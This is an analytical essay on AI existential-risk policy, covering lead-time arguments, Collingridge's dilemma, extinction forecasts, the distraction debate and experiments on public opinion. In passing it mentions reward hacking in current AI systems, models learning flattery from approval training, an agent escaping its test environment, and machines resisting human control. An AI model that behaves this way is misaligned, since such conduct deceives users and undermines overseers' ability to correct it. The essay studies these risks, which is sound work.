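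Some work is more valuable when done early. If a whole field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting its course now saves more effort than correcting it later. People who train early in their careers also have longer to use what they learn. Recruiting others can multiply effort. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

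Ord also considered what he called serial depth. Some research may have to go through stages in order, just as builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. He was least sure of this reason because the examples he knew from business involved delays of only a couple of years. It matters a good deal for the lead-time argument, because if many people could share fifteen years' worth of safety work, a later generation could spend more money and finish sooner.

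Ord concluded that the next decade should be spent mainly on setting direction, building skills and recruiting, and that most research on specific risks should come afterwards. He made exceptions for research that would show whether a risk was credible, or make the subject respectable enough to attract other academics.

He later added an argument from his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt that partly reverses this advice. If the danger comes early, fewer people will have worked on it, so each extra person will make more difference. Suppose the field will have 50 years of research behind it if the danger comes early and 5,000 if it comes late, and that an extra year of research is a hundred times as useful in the early case. Even if the chance of the early case is only 10%, preparing for it is worth about eleven times as much as preparing for the late one.

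This hedge now looks wise. Ord relied on a survey whose median date for human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most eminent researchers. Anyone who followed his original schedule strictly would have started most of the technical work in about 2024. If the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update is right that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, they would have had only about three years.

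In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives 2038 as his median date for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% range of three to a hundred years away. He thinks the question will probably stay open until the events happen, so nobody can wait for an answer before acting. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year shouldn't assume it won't erupt, even though it probably won't.

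Slow projects can still be worthwhile under the same uncertainty. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and Ord sees about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive first, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He thinks the world as a whole does too little to prepare for an early arrival, but specialists may be focusing on one too heavily.

### Airbags before cars

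Michael Littman made a more specific case for waiting than Ng did. In a 2015 interview, he compared designing safety mechanisms for AGI to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the remark in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023) and reply that safety researchers have since published many papers. That is a weak answer, because Littman doubted that such papers would be useful, and the number published doesn't show that they are.

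In *Conversation with Michael Littman* (Kaufman, 2017), Littman said he thought AGI was still many breakthroughs away. In his view, safety researchers were making deductions that were consistent with one another, but nobody was testing them against the world. He thought that if nobody could tell whether this work was making progress, it probably wasn't.

Alexander's readers had raised a similar objection. They argued that if Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock their punch cards away from German spies. Alexander replied that some problems affect whole classes of machine, regardless of engineering details, and that people could study them without knowing what the first AGI would look like. He gave three examples, which have since fared very differently.

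The first was *wireheading*. Some patients with electrodes in the reward centres of their brains, given a button to activate them, press it thousands of times an hour and lose interest in everything else. Alexander expected a machine that learned from rewards to have the same weakness. He recalled a program that had learned to set its own score to an absurdly high number, though he couldn't find the source. This was a good prediction, because reward hacking is now a common fault in leading AI systems.

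Alexander also worried about Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. A machine that reasoned this way might obey anyone who threatened it with a large enough punishment, however unlikely the punishment was. So far, the failures of AI systems have had little to do with this problem.

His third example was a machine that follows orders too literally, such as one that ends world hunger by killing everyone who is hungry. Modern language models usually understand what people mean, so the crude version of this worry has faded. But Alexander also said that a machine might understand its makers without wanting what they want, and nobody has ruled that out.

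### What the early work was worth

Some early technical work proved useful. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere, treated reward hacking and harmful side effects as problems that people could study in ordinary learning systems. Littman, who had only skimmed it, told Kaufman that getting better at specifying what we want was a great research problem and would be useful right away. He didn't think it would help with AGI, because he didn't believe neural networks and reinforcement learning could lead there without new ideas about intelligence. The strongest AI agents in 2026 still rely on both techniques, so that research has stayed relevant longer than he expected.

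The clearest success came in 2017, when Paul Christiano, Shane Legg, Dario Amodei and others taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without writing down what a good backflip is. They showed people pairs of short clips and asked which looked better, then trained the robot on the answers. OpenAI later used the same approach to train ChatGPT. The approach made language models much better at doing what users want, but also much easier to sell, which probably helped bring more powerful AI sooner. Training on people's approval can also teach a model to flatter them.

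More theoretical work has had less effect. Soares and Fallenstein's *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* proposed research on decision theory, on how to reason about mathematical facts not yet worked out, and on how a machine can reason about a smarter one. Little of this has influenced how current models are trained, and MIRI has since turned mainly to policy and public communication. The work could still matter for future machines, but its limited influence so far supports Ord's point about nearsightedness.

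Building up a field of experts may have been the best investment. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier and not knowing what he meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice. This shows that people could build up expertise before it was needed, though the number of experts doesn't measure how much safer they have made anyone.

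These examples are enough to reject the strong form of the premise, since people who started in 2016 and 2017 produced things that developers use today. But the examples are selected, and most of the useful technical work was about systems that already existed. Littman's objection still applies to safeguards for a machine unlike any built so far.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time they understand the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

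One of his examples was the car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Nobody on the commission could have designed an airbag, so Littman has a point. But by the time people understood what cars would do to the air and to the layout of cities, millions of jobs and homes depended on them.

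Collingridge's remedy was to prefer choices that are easy to correct later. This is more useful advice for AI than a general instruction to act early or late. A company that offers a model through its own website can withdraw it when a fault appears, but it can't take back model weights it has published for anyone to download. A government that wants to keep its options open should therefore examine a decision to publish weights more closely than a decision to offer a model through a website, even if it has no idea when AGI will arrive.

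Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh make the related point that decisions about a technology now may heavily constrain later ones. The philosopher Huw Price quotes them in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), where he argues for dealing with short-term and long-term AI risks together.

The dilemma also gives sceptics a reason to be wary of early rules, which may address minor problems, miss serious ones and become hard to change. It supports cheap research and reversible decisions more strongly than it supports detailed regulation of machines that don't exist.

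### When effects fade

Some people defend work on existential risk by appealing to *longtermism*, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the very distant future. If humanity could survive for another 500 million years, even a tiny improvement in its chances of doing so seems to outweigh everything else.

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* examines the objection that we can't predict the long-term effects of our actions well enough for them to guide us. More is at stake the further ahead we look, but our ability to predictably influence the future shrinks, and the case for longtermism depends on which changes faster. Tarsney knows of no set of forecasts reaching more than a century ahead that we could use to measure how quickly accuracy declines at that range.

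Tarsney focuses on attempts to put the world into a better, lasting state. Such an attempt works only if the new state is much better than the alternative and people can make it noticeably more likely. Each state must also be one that would last if it came about. Preventing a war in 2040 has no effect on the year 3000 if the countries involved would have recovered by then.

Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper describes its central comparison, between two ways to spend $1 million. One is public health in poor countries, which would give people an expected 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The other is pandemic research that might prevent an existential catastrophe. A later event, such as a different catastrophe, could cancel the benefit of the research. If such an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the benefit lasts a hundred years on average, however long humanity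 might otherwise have survived.

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) uses a related model to argue that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, so it can expect to survive four more. Removing the risk from this century alone would raise that to five. If the risk were 1% per century, removing this century's risk would also add one century, raising the expected number from 99 to 100. The gain is much larger if the danger is concentrated in the present, but pessimists then have to explain why it would pass.

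Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks strong if we simply maximise expected value and are willing to act on tiny chances of enormous benefits. Without that willingness, the case may depend on assumptions about the future that are plausible but far from obvious.

This objection weakens the lead-time argument much less. If AI could cause a catastrophe by 2050, most of the people it threatened would already be alive, and preventing it would be worthwhile even if every benefit disappeared by 2100. Only someone who accepts that the danger is very improbable, and counts on trillions of future lives to outweigh that improbability, has to rely on Tarsney's smaller probabilities.

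### Putting a number on extinction

The lead-time argument still depends on roughly how likely a catastrophe is. The best-known estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, where specialists and superforecasters judged how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
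| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that the experts' upper quartile is at least a hundred times the superforecasters' lower quartile. Even the lower of the two medians, 0.38%, is equivalent to about 30 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. Someone who trusted that number would want governments to do much more.

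The tournament gave participants months to argue and paid them for persuading others, but its organisers reported that "few minds were changed". Their eight-week discussion in 2023 also left the two sides far apart. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast to find out why optimists and pessimists disagree about existential risk. Several language models broke each guest's reasoning into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values, and two people checked the results for thirty speakers. The two groups disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agreed that extinction would be unacceptable and on what AI could currently do, but they disagreed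 about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

Evidence could in principle settle disagreements of this kind, but the most decisive evidence about whether people can recover from a failure would be an actual failure. This is why people can argue for months without changing either side's view. Podcast guests may also hold their views more firmly than other researchers do.

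### Can such numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore these probabilities, though they don't object to forecasting as research. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and a forecaster's estimate of 3% is not an explanation. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate.

One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there are no past cases of AI causing extinction. People have tried comparing such an extinction with the extinction of animal species and with the Industrial Revolution, but neither comparison shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

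Another way to estimate the probability is to derive it from a reliable theory. This is possible for asteroids, because physicists can use thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones happen and how much damage they would do. The force of Russell's comparison therefore depends on asteroid impacts being one of the few existential risks that people can calculate.

The remaining way is to rely on the forecaster's judgement, perhaps because of a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at forecasting elections is no evidence of skill at forecasting extinction. They add that track records can hardly reveal whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom reports it exactly while the other never gives a figure below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, it takes about a trillion questions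 for their Brier scores to show reliably which is better.

That number overstates the difficulty. If both forecasters answered the same questions, the luck in their scores would largely cancel out, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough. If all the questions were about events with a chance below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. That is still more than any tournament has asked, but organisers could reduce this obstacle. A more serious problem would remain, because skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to AI.

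Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes anyone who calls a real danger impossible, encourages unsure forecasters to choose a number near the top of their range. These suspicions are reasonable, but Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons forecasters might guess too low, so their list can't show whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.

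Price's rule is "big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. He was replying to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that made its booster rockets, had warned that the rubber seals could fail in cold weather. The night before the launch, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous, and the company at first recommended a delay. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

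The physicist Richard Feynman later found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Two shuttles were lost in 135 missions, so the engineers were close. Estimates can differ by a factor of a thousand even when one side has good reasons for its number, which weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from the wide spread of AI estimates. But the engineers had designed the part that failed and could explain how cold would affect it. Narayanan and Kapoor find that kind of justification missing for AI. Price accepts that it was much clearer who the experts were in the *Challenger* case.

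For AI, Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial flying, about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everyone. This limit is hard to apply because AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight, with a beginning and an end. The risk could be counted per model, per year or per century, and one in ten million would be a very different standard in each case.

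A critic could object that a low enough bar would forbid almost anything, since anyone can invent a terrible disaster and give it a tiny probability. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging". Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of the tournament's 3%, but Price's answer assumes that the experts' numbers are meaningful, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

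The two sides also place the burden of proof differently. Price borrows a comparison between emergency rooms and criminal courts from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is so serious. A criminal court lets some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks society should treat warnings about AI as an emergency room treats chest pain. Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to the court, since they think people who want to restrict AI have to prove their case.

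Both positions can be right, because they mostly concern different measures. Safety research and testing cost little compared with the possible loss, so a rough, disputed probability is enough to justify them. Banning a type of AI needs stronger evidence, and the people who would lose out can fairly ask for more than a median of guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and say governments should act.

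They go further and claim that restricting AI is likely to *increase* existential risk. They promise to argue for this elsewhere, but it is also a prediction about an unprecedented event, so their objections to other people's forecasts apply to it too.

They would have governments use forecasts of milestones, such as scores on tests of AI or its effects on jobs, instead of forecasts of extinction. Milestone forecasts have the advantage that people can check them within a few years, but forecasters in the 2022 tournament did badly on this kind of question. A government could avoid forecasting by deciding in advance what it will do when AI reaches a given level. That works for a measure it can bring in quickly, such as an extra round of testing. If the measure takes fifteen years to develop, the government has to start before the milestone, so it still has to guess how much time is left.

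## Whether attention to distant AI risk takes resources from present harms

Early work on a distant danger can be worthwhile in itself and still do harm if it takes money and attention from something more urgent. This claim is the first half of the fifth sceptical premise. Many critics made this argument in 2023, after two open letters from people worried about AI. One asked companies to pause training their most powerful models for six months, and the other called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

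Philosophers call the critics' case the distraction argument. It has four steps:

1. Attention and money are limited.
2. Talk of distant catastrophe draws on the same supply as work on present harms, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.
3. The present harms are more certain, or easier to do something about.
4. So the talk does more harm than good.

Hardly anyone denies that attention is limited, so the argument depends mostly on whether attention to distant AI risk displaces attention to present harms in particular. A news story about extinction could replace one about football rather than one about biased software.

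The third step is easier to accept because present harms are already happening. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority? (2023)* argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and expressed doubt that extinction from AI was as pressing as the pandemic or the threat of nuclear war. The lead-time argument partly answers this, because a distant danger can still require work now.

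### Four critics

The journal *Nature* published the best-known version of this argument in a June 2023 editorial, which the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, has excerpted. *Nature*'s editors thought that picturing AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also thought it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. *Marginal Revolution's Nature on AGI risk (2023)* quotes their demand that governments also consult communities at risk from AI's harms and researchers who study those harms. Neither complaint is mainly about a shortage of attention, although summits have a limited number of places.

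Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected that the pause letter addressed none of the harms already under way. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, named three: companies exploiting workers and taking people's data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts blame from the companies to the machines. They wanted rules that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks for synthetic media, so part of the dispute is about the reasons for these measures.

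David Thorstad is more concerned with charitable money. He told the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025 that philanthropists had moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, into AI safety from efforts that save lives at about $5,000 each. He also thinks people worried about extinction have captured the term "AI safety", which makes it harder to fund work on other dangers, such as military AI.

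In his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Andrew Ng warned that leaders in Congress and the White House have "limited bandwidth" for AI, so worries about catastrophe may distract them from risky products. This could happen even if everyone who warns of extinction is sincere. Ng also accused large companies of exaggerating fears to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. That accusation requires evidence about motives because it alleges a deliberate strategy.

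Ng also tried to show how unlikely extinction is. He guessed a 0.1% chance that a leading AI system would adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity, a 1% chance that other systems would fail to stop it, and a 1% chance that it would gain the means. Multiplying these gives one in ten million over a century. But the second and third figures have to be estimated as if the earlier steps had already happened. If one system went wrong because of the way companies train all of them, the others might well share the fault. Raising the last two figures to 20% and 10% gives one in 50,000, 200 times Ng's answer. He called his estimate hypothetical and his assumptions debatable, so the estimate is weak support for ignoring the risk.

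A milder position is also common. AlgorithmWatch (2025), a European non-profit, takes long-term risks seriously but thinks superintelligence receives "outsized attention" when existing models already need governing.

### A fixed pool or a growing field

*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes two ways that concern about extinction could affect attention to AI's other effects on society. If the total attention people give to AI's effects is fixed, more attention to extinction leaves less for everything else. But alarm about extinction might also persuade people that AI's effects matter in general, and some of the new interest could go to bias and privacy. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who mostly sympathizes with AI safety, says only evidence can settle which effect is larger.

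A fall in other risks' share of AI coverage does not prove that they receive less coverage. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories a month about AI's risks, 10 of them on extinction, and then raises those 10 to 30. If the total stays at 100, stories on other risks fall from 90 to 70. If the total grows to 140, stories on other risks rise to 110, even though their share falls from 90% to 79%.

Some resources are fixed, at least for a while. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 had four round tables on risks, and three of them were on subjects related to existential risk. Adding a session on discrimination would have meant lengthening the agenda or dropping a session on something else. The organisers said that other international bodies were already dealing with such harms.

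Thorstad's complaint about philanthropy also applies when the pool of money is fixed, since a donor can't spend the same dollar twice. The host of Into AI Safety estimated that AI safety received about $180 million in 2024, about $136 million of it from Open Philanthropy. At $5,000 a life, that $136 million could have saved about 27,000 people. If the money would otherwise have gone to global health, this is a serious loss, but it fell on people at risk of malaria rather than people whom an algorithm had treated unfairly. Open Philanthropy still gave about twice as much to global health as to AI safety that year.

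### Testing the argument

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the most careful examination of the distraction argument. They reconstruct it around four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. They then ask whether each effect is real, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

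Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives are prominent in policy debates about many industries, and they usually play down risks, as tobacco companies did. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that AI companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. That year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

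They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, which is a fair judgement of the evidence critics have offered. But they make the argument easier to attack than it should be by listing all four effects in a single premise, when a critic needs only one of them to be true and harmful. Google's apology shows that companies respond to public embarrassment, but it doesn't show what they tell legislators in private. Risto Uuk, one of the authors, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

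Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are likely. Removing biased and toxic material from training data may help with discrimination but do nothing about a machine that resists human control.

### Do large companies benefit from the fear?

Andrew Ng told an interviewer in October 2023 that some large companies were "creating fear of AI" because they wanted to avoid open-source rivals, as quoted in *SiliconANGLE's Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction (2023)*. His accusation has a sound economic basis, because the cost of complying with rules often doesn't depend much on a company's size. If a licence cost $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of its revenue on the licence, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half.

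Ng's suspicion that AI companies want regulation as a barrier to competitors has some support, since Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed licensing to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. But in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required precautions against catastrophe from the largest models, and that Governor Newsom vetoed. Companies that wanted such rules to keep out competitors would have had reason to support it. Their opposition fits *Nature*'s suspicion better than Ng's. Executives may like governments to consult them about the danger but prefer to regulate themselves.

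Later rules can be designed to burden start-ups less than a licence required of every developer would. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which didn't fit the idea of a conspiracy by big technology companies. His case shows that some warnings are independent of the companies, but not that all are. Swoboda and colleagues mention a whistleblower complaint alleging that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks. That would be strange behaviour for a company trying to spread alarm, though it might simply want to control who discusses the risks.

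Fortune (2026) reported in July that staff at several rival AI companies had signed a joint statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "pace" AI development. The statement didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Such tools would mainly restrain the signatories' own employers, which counts against Ng's theory. But a slowdown could also protect the leading companies' position, and we can't infer the companies' motives from their employees' views.

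A company can also profit from a warning that is sincere and correct, so even good evidence of a commercial motive would not show whether the danger is real.

### Measures that serve both

Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 TIME article, that dealing with AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. If the same work reduces both kinds of risk, funding one need not mean neglecting the other.

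Testing is the simplest example of a measure that addresses both present harms and distant risks. A government laboratory with access to a model before release can check whether it gives worse medical advice to some groups and whether it helps people make weapons. A duty to report incidents could cover both a chatbot that encourages suicide and an agent that escapes from its test environment. Liability, which makes developers pay for damage their products cause, gives them a reason to prevent many sorts of harm, and nobody has to predict which will come first. It works badly for extinction, since nobody would be left to sue, but it could still discourage the carelessness that leads to it.

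Ng supports some of this. He asked the Senate to fund agencies such as NIST to estimate the chances of both catastrophic harms and lesser ones, such as misinformation and bias. He also wanted the largest platforms to be more open about their effects.

Sharing has limits, however, because a testing team still has to decide what to test for. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or free speech. The institute narrowed its work in the way critics feared, but the stated reason was national security, and fear of extinction may have had little to do with it.

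Arvind Narayanan once made the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. He thinks coalitions that campaign on present harms and those that campaign on existential risk have often benefited from each other since President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, though they are generally unwilling to work together.

### What the press and the government pay attention to

If talk of extinction had come to dominate discussion of AI, this should be visible in news coverage and government documents. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, examined 16,312 English-language news articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, similarly examined 684 US federal documents on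 AI, including proposed and enacted laws, from January 2020 to January 2026. The two studies' categories don't match exactly, and one article or document can count towards several.

| Subject | News articles (Allaham and colleagues) | Federal documents (Hung and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm, or inequality and worse jobs | 25.3% | 5.3% |
| Deception and manipulation, or disinformation and surveillance | 18.5% | 19.0% |
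| Privacy | 13.6% | 26.9% |
| Discrimination | 13.0% | 12.7% |
| Existential risk, or AI pursuing its own goals | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| Environmental harm | 1.9% | 5.6% |

Discrimination receives about twice as much attention as existential risk in both columns. Only ten of the 684 documents set out detailed measures against AI with its own goals, compared with 37 for discrimination and 48 for privacy. Catastrophe looks more prominent if it is defined more broadly, since 123 documents mention dangerous capabilities and 112 mention cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm.

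Some present harms seem neglected. Only seven federal documents deal in detail with inequality and worse jobs, and only two with environmental harm. But Hung and colleagues suggest another reason: such questions are about who should gain and who should lose, which makes agreement difficult. If so, less talk of extinction wouldn't necessarily get these harms more attention.

Both studies used language models to sort the texts. In a check of 1,060 harms from the news articles, the model had put about 15% in a clearly wrong category. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, because many were behind paywalls or had disappeared. Hung and colleagues counted only documents specifically about AI, so they left out general laws against discrimination and fraud, which already cover many present harms.

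*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media (2025)* found that journalists tend to focus on tangible social harms, while researchers often concentrate on technical failures and limits of AI systems. Present harms could therefore get too little attention from researchers even if the press covers them adequately.

### What lawmakers have done

Laws are a stronger test than mentions, because passing them uses up the limited time that Ng was worried about.

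| Measure | Present harms | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force August 2024 | Bans some uses and regulates others, such as hiring and lending | Makes developers of the most capable general models assess and reduce large-scale risks |
| Californian deepfake laws, September 2024 | Restrict some AI fakes | |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | | Would have required precautions for the largest models |
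| US Take It Down Act, May 2025 | Makes platforms remove intimate images shared without consent, including AI fakes | |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | | Makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 243, October 2025 | Requires safeguards for companion chatbots, including for suicidal users | |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | | Sets duties similar to those in SB 53 |

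Newsom signed SB 53 and SB 243 within about two weeks of each other, so attention to catastrophic risk didn't prevent action on present harms in California that autumn. Europe addressed both in a single law. When the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay that law's rules on uses such as hiring and lending by up to sixteen months, it cited late technical standards and the burden on business. Concern about competitiveness seems more likely to delay those protections than concern about extinction is.

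The table is a selection, and counting laws says little about how strong they are or whether anyone enforces them.

### Money and attention after the letters

Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, published the most direct study of this question in December 2023. He looked at what happened to people and organisations working on present harms after interest in existential risk surged that spring. Häggström and Swoboda et al. both rely on his study.

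Google searches for present AI harms mostly held steady or rose. In Grunewald's statistical model, extra interest in existential risk was associated with somewhat less interest in copyright and somewhat more in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Prominent critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained followers on Twitter faster than before.

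Funding also held up. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from about $114,000 a year under its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work that included present harms. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs alongside more extreme dangers.

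These results rule out a sudden collapse in support for work on present harms. They are much weaker evidence about slower effects, because foundations may have decided on the 2023 grants before the letters appeared. Newer figures on these organisations' funding would help more than another count of searches.

The larger difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without the letters. ChatGPT had appeared a few months earlier and raised interest in almost everything to do with AI. If funding for work on bias doubled but would have tripled had nobody mentioned extinction, the distraction argument would be right despite the growth. Critics could just as easily blame the letters for a fall in funding caused by a recession. Grunewald tries to account for general interest in AI in his model, but he assumes that nothing else affected both subjects at once, which he admits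 is unlikely.

A better test would compare similar institutions that were exposed to the alarm at different times or to different degrees. For example, a researcher could compare legislatures that held hearings on extinction with similar ones that didn't, counting the bills on bias or privacy that each passed before and after the hearings. This comparison would still be imperfect, because legislatures that hold such hearings were probably already more interested in AI. Survey experiments avoid that problem by choosing at random who reads about extinction, but they measure what individuals think, not what foundations or governments do.

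### The reverse worry

Attention to present harms could also delay preparation for larger ones. *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, a forum post that lists arguments on both sides, includes the reply that laws already cover many current harms but few address threats of extinction, which would take more effort to prepare for. This reply reverses the distraction argument but shares its assumption that present harms and extinction risks compete for a fixed supply of attention and resources.

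Häggström noticed that people who work on AI ethics often ask people in AI safety to be quieter, but he found few examples of the reverse. Hinton considers the replacement of humanity a more serious threat than discrimination, but he doesn't ask people to stop discussing discrimination, and says they must confront it urgently.

*Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) criticised *Nature* for not considering what would happen if the journal was wrong. The same concern led Price to compare warnings about AI with chest pain in an emergency room. That concern is a good reason not to silence the discussion, but it doesn't settle how to divide a budget, because we know that neglecting present harms is already hurting particular people.

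California may be an example of such a delay. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it concentrated on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might do as much damage. He signed SB 53, a weaker law on the same subject, exactly a year later. If concern about more ordinary systems caused the veto, it delayed the state's preparation by a year. But Newsom also said the bill could burden California's AI companies and hold back innovation, so he might well have vetoed it anyway.

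## What talk of distant AI catastrophe does to public opinion

The second half of the fifth sceptical premise is that talk of catastrophe distorts public opinion, for example by making present harms seem minor. But worrying more about one risk may not mean worrying less about another, even though a foundation that gives more to one cause usually has less for others. Someone can fear both extinction and losing a job. Researchers can test the effect on opinion more directly than the rest of the distraction argument, by choosing at random who reads about catastrophe.

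### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test. The two political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. They registered their 69 hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

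One group read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, each with a few opening lines. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing consistent across topics.

In February, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that the answers might mix likelihood with severity, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the answers. With 69 hypotheses, three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance, so the last column corrects for the number of tests.

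| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
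| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made catastrophe seem slightly more plausible. The rise of 0.28 is what we would see if 28 in every 100 people moved up one step on a five-point scale. Participants still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

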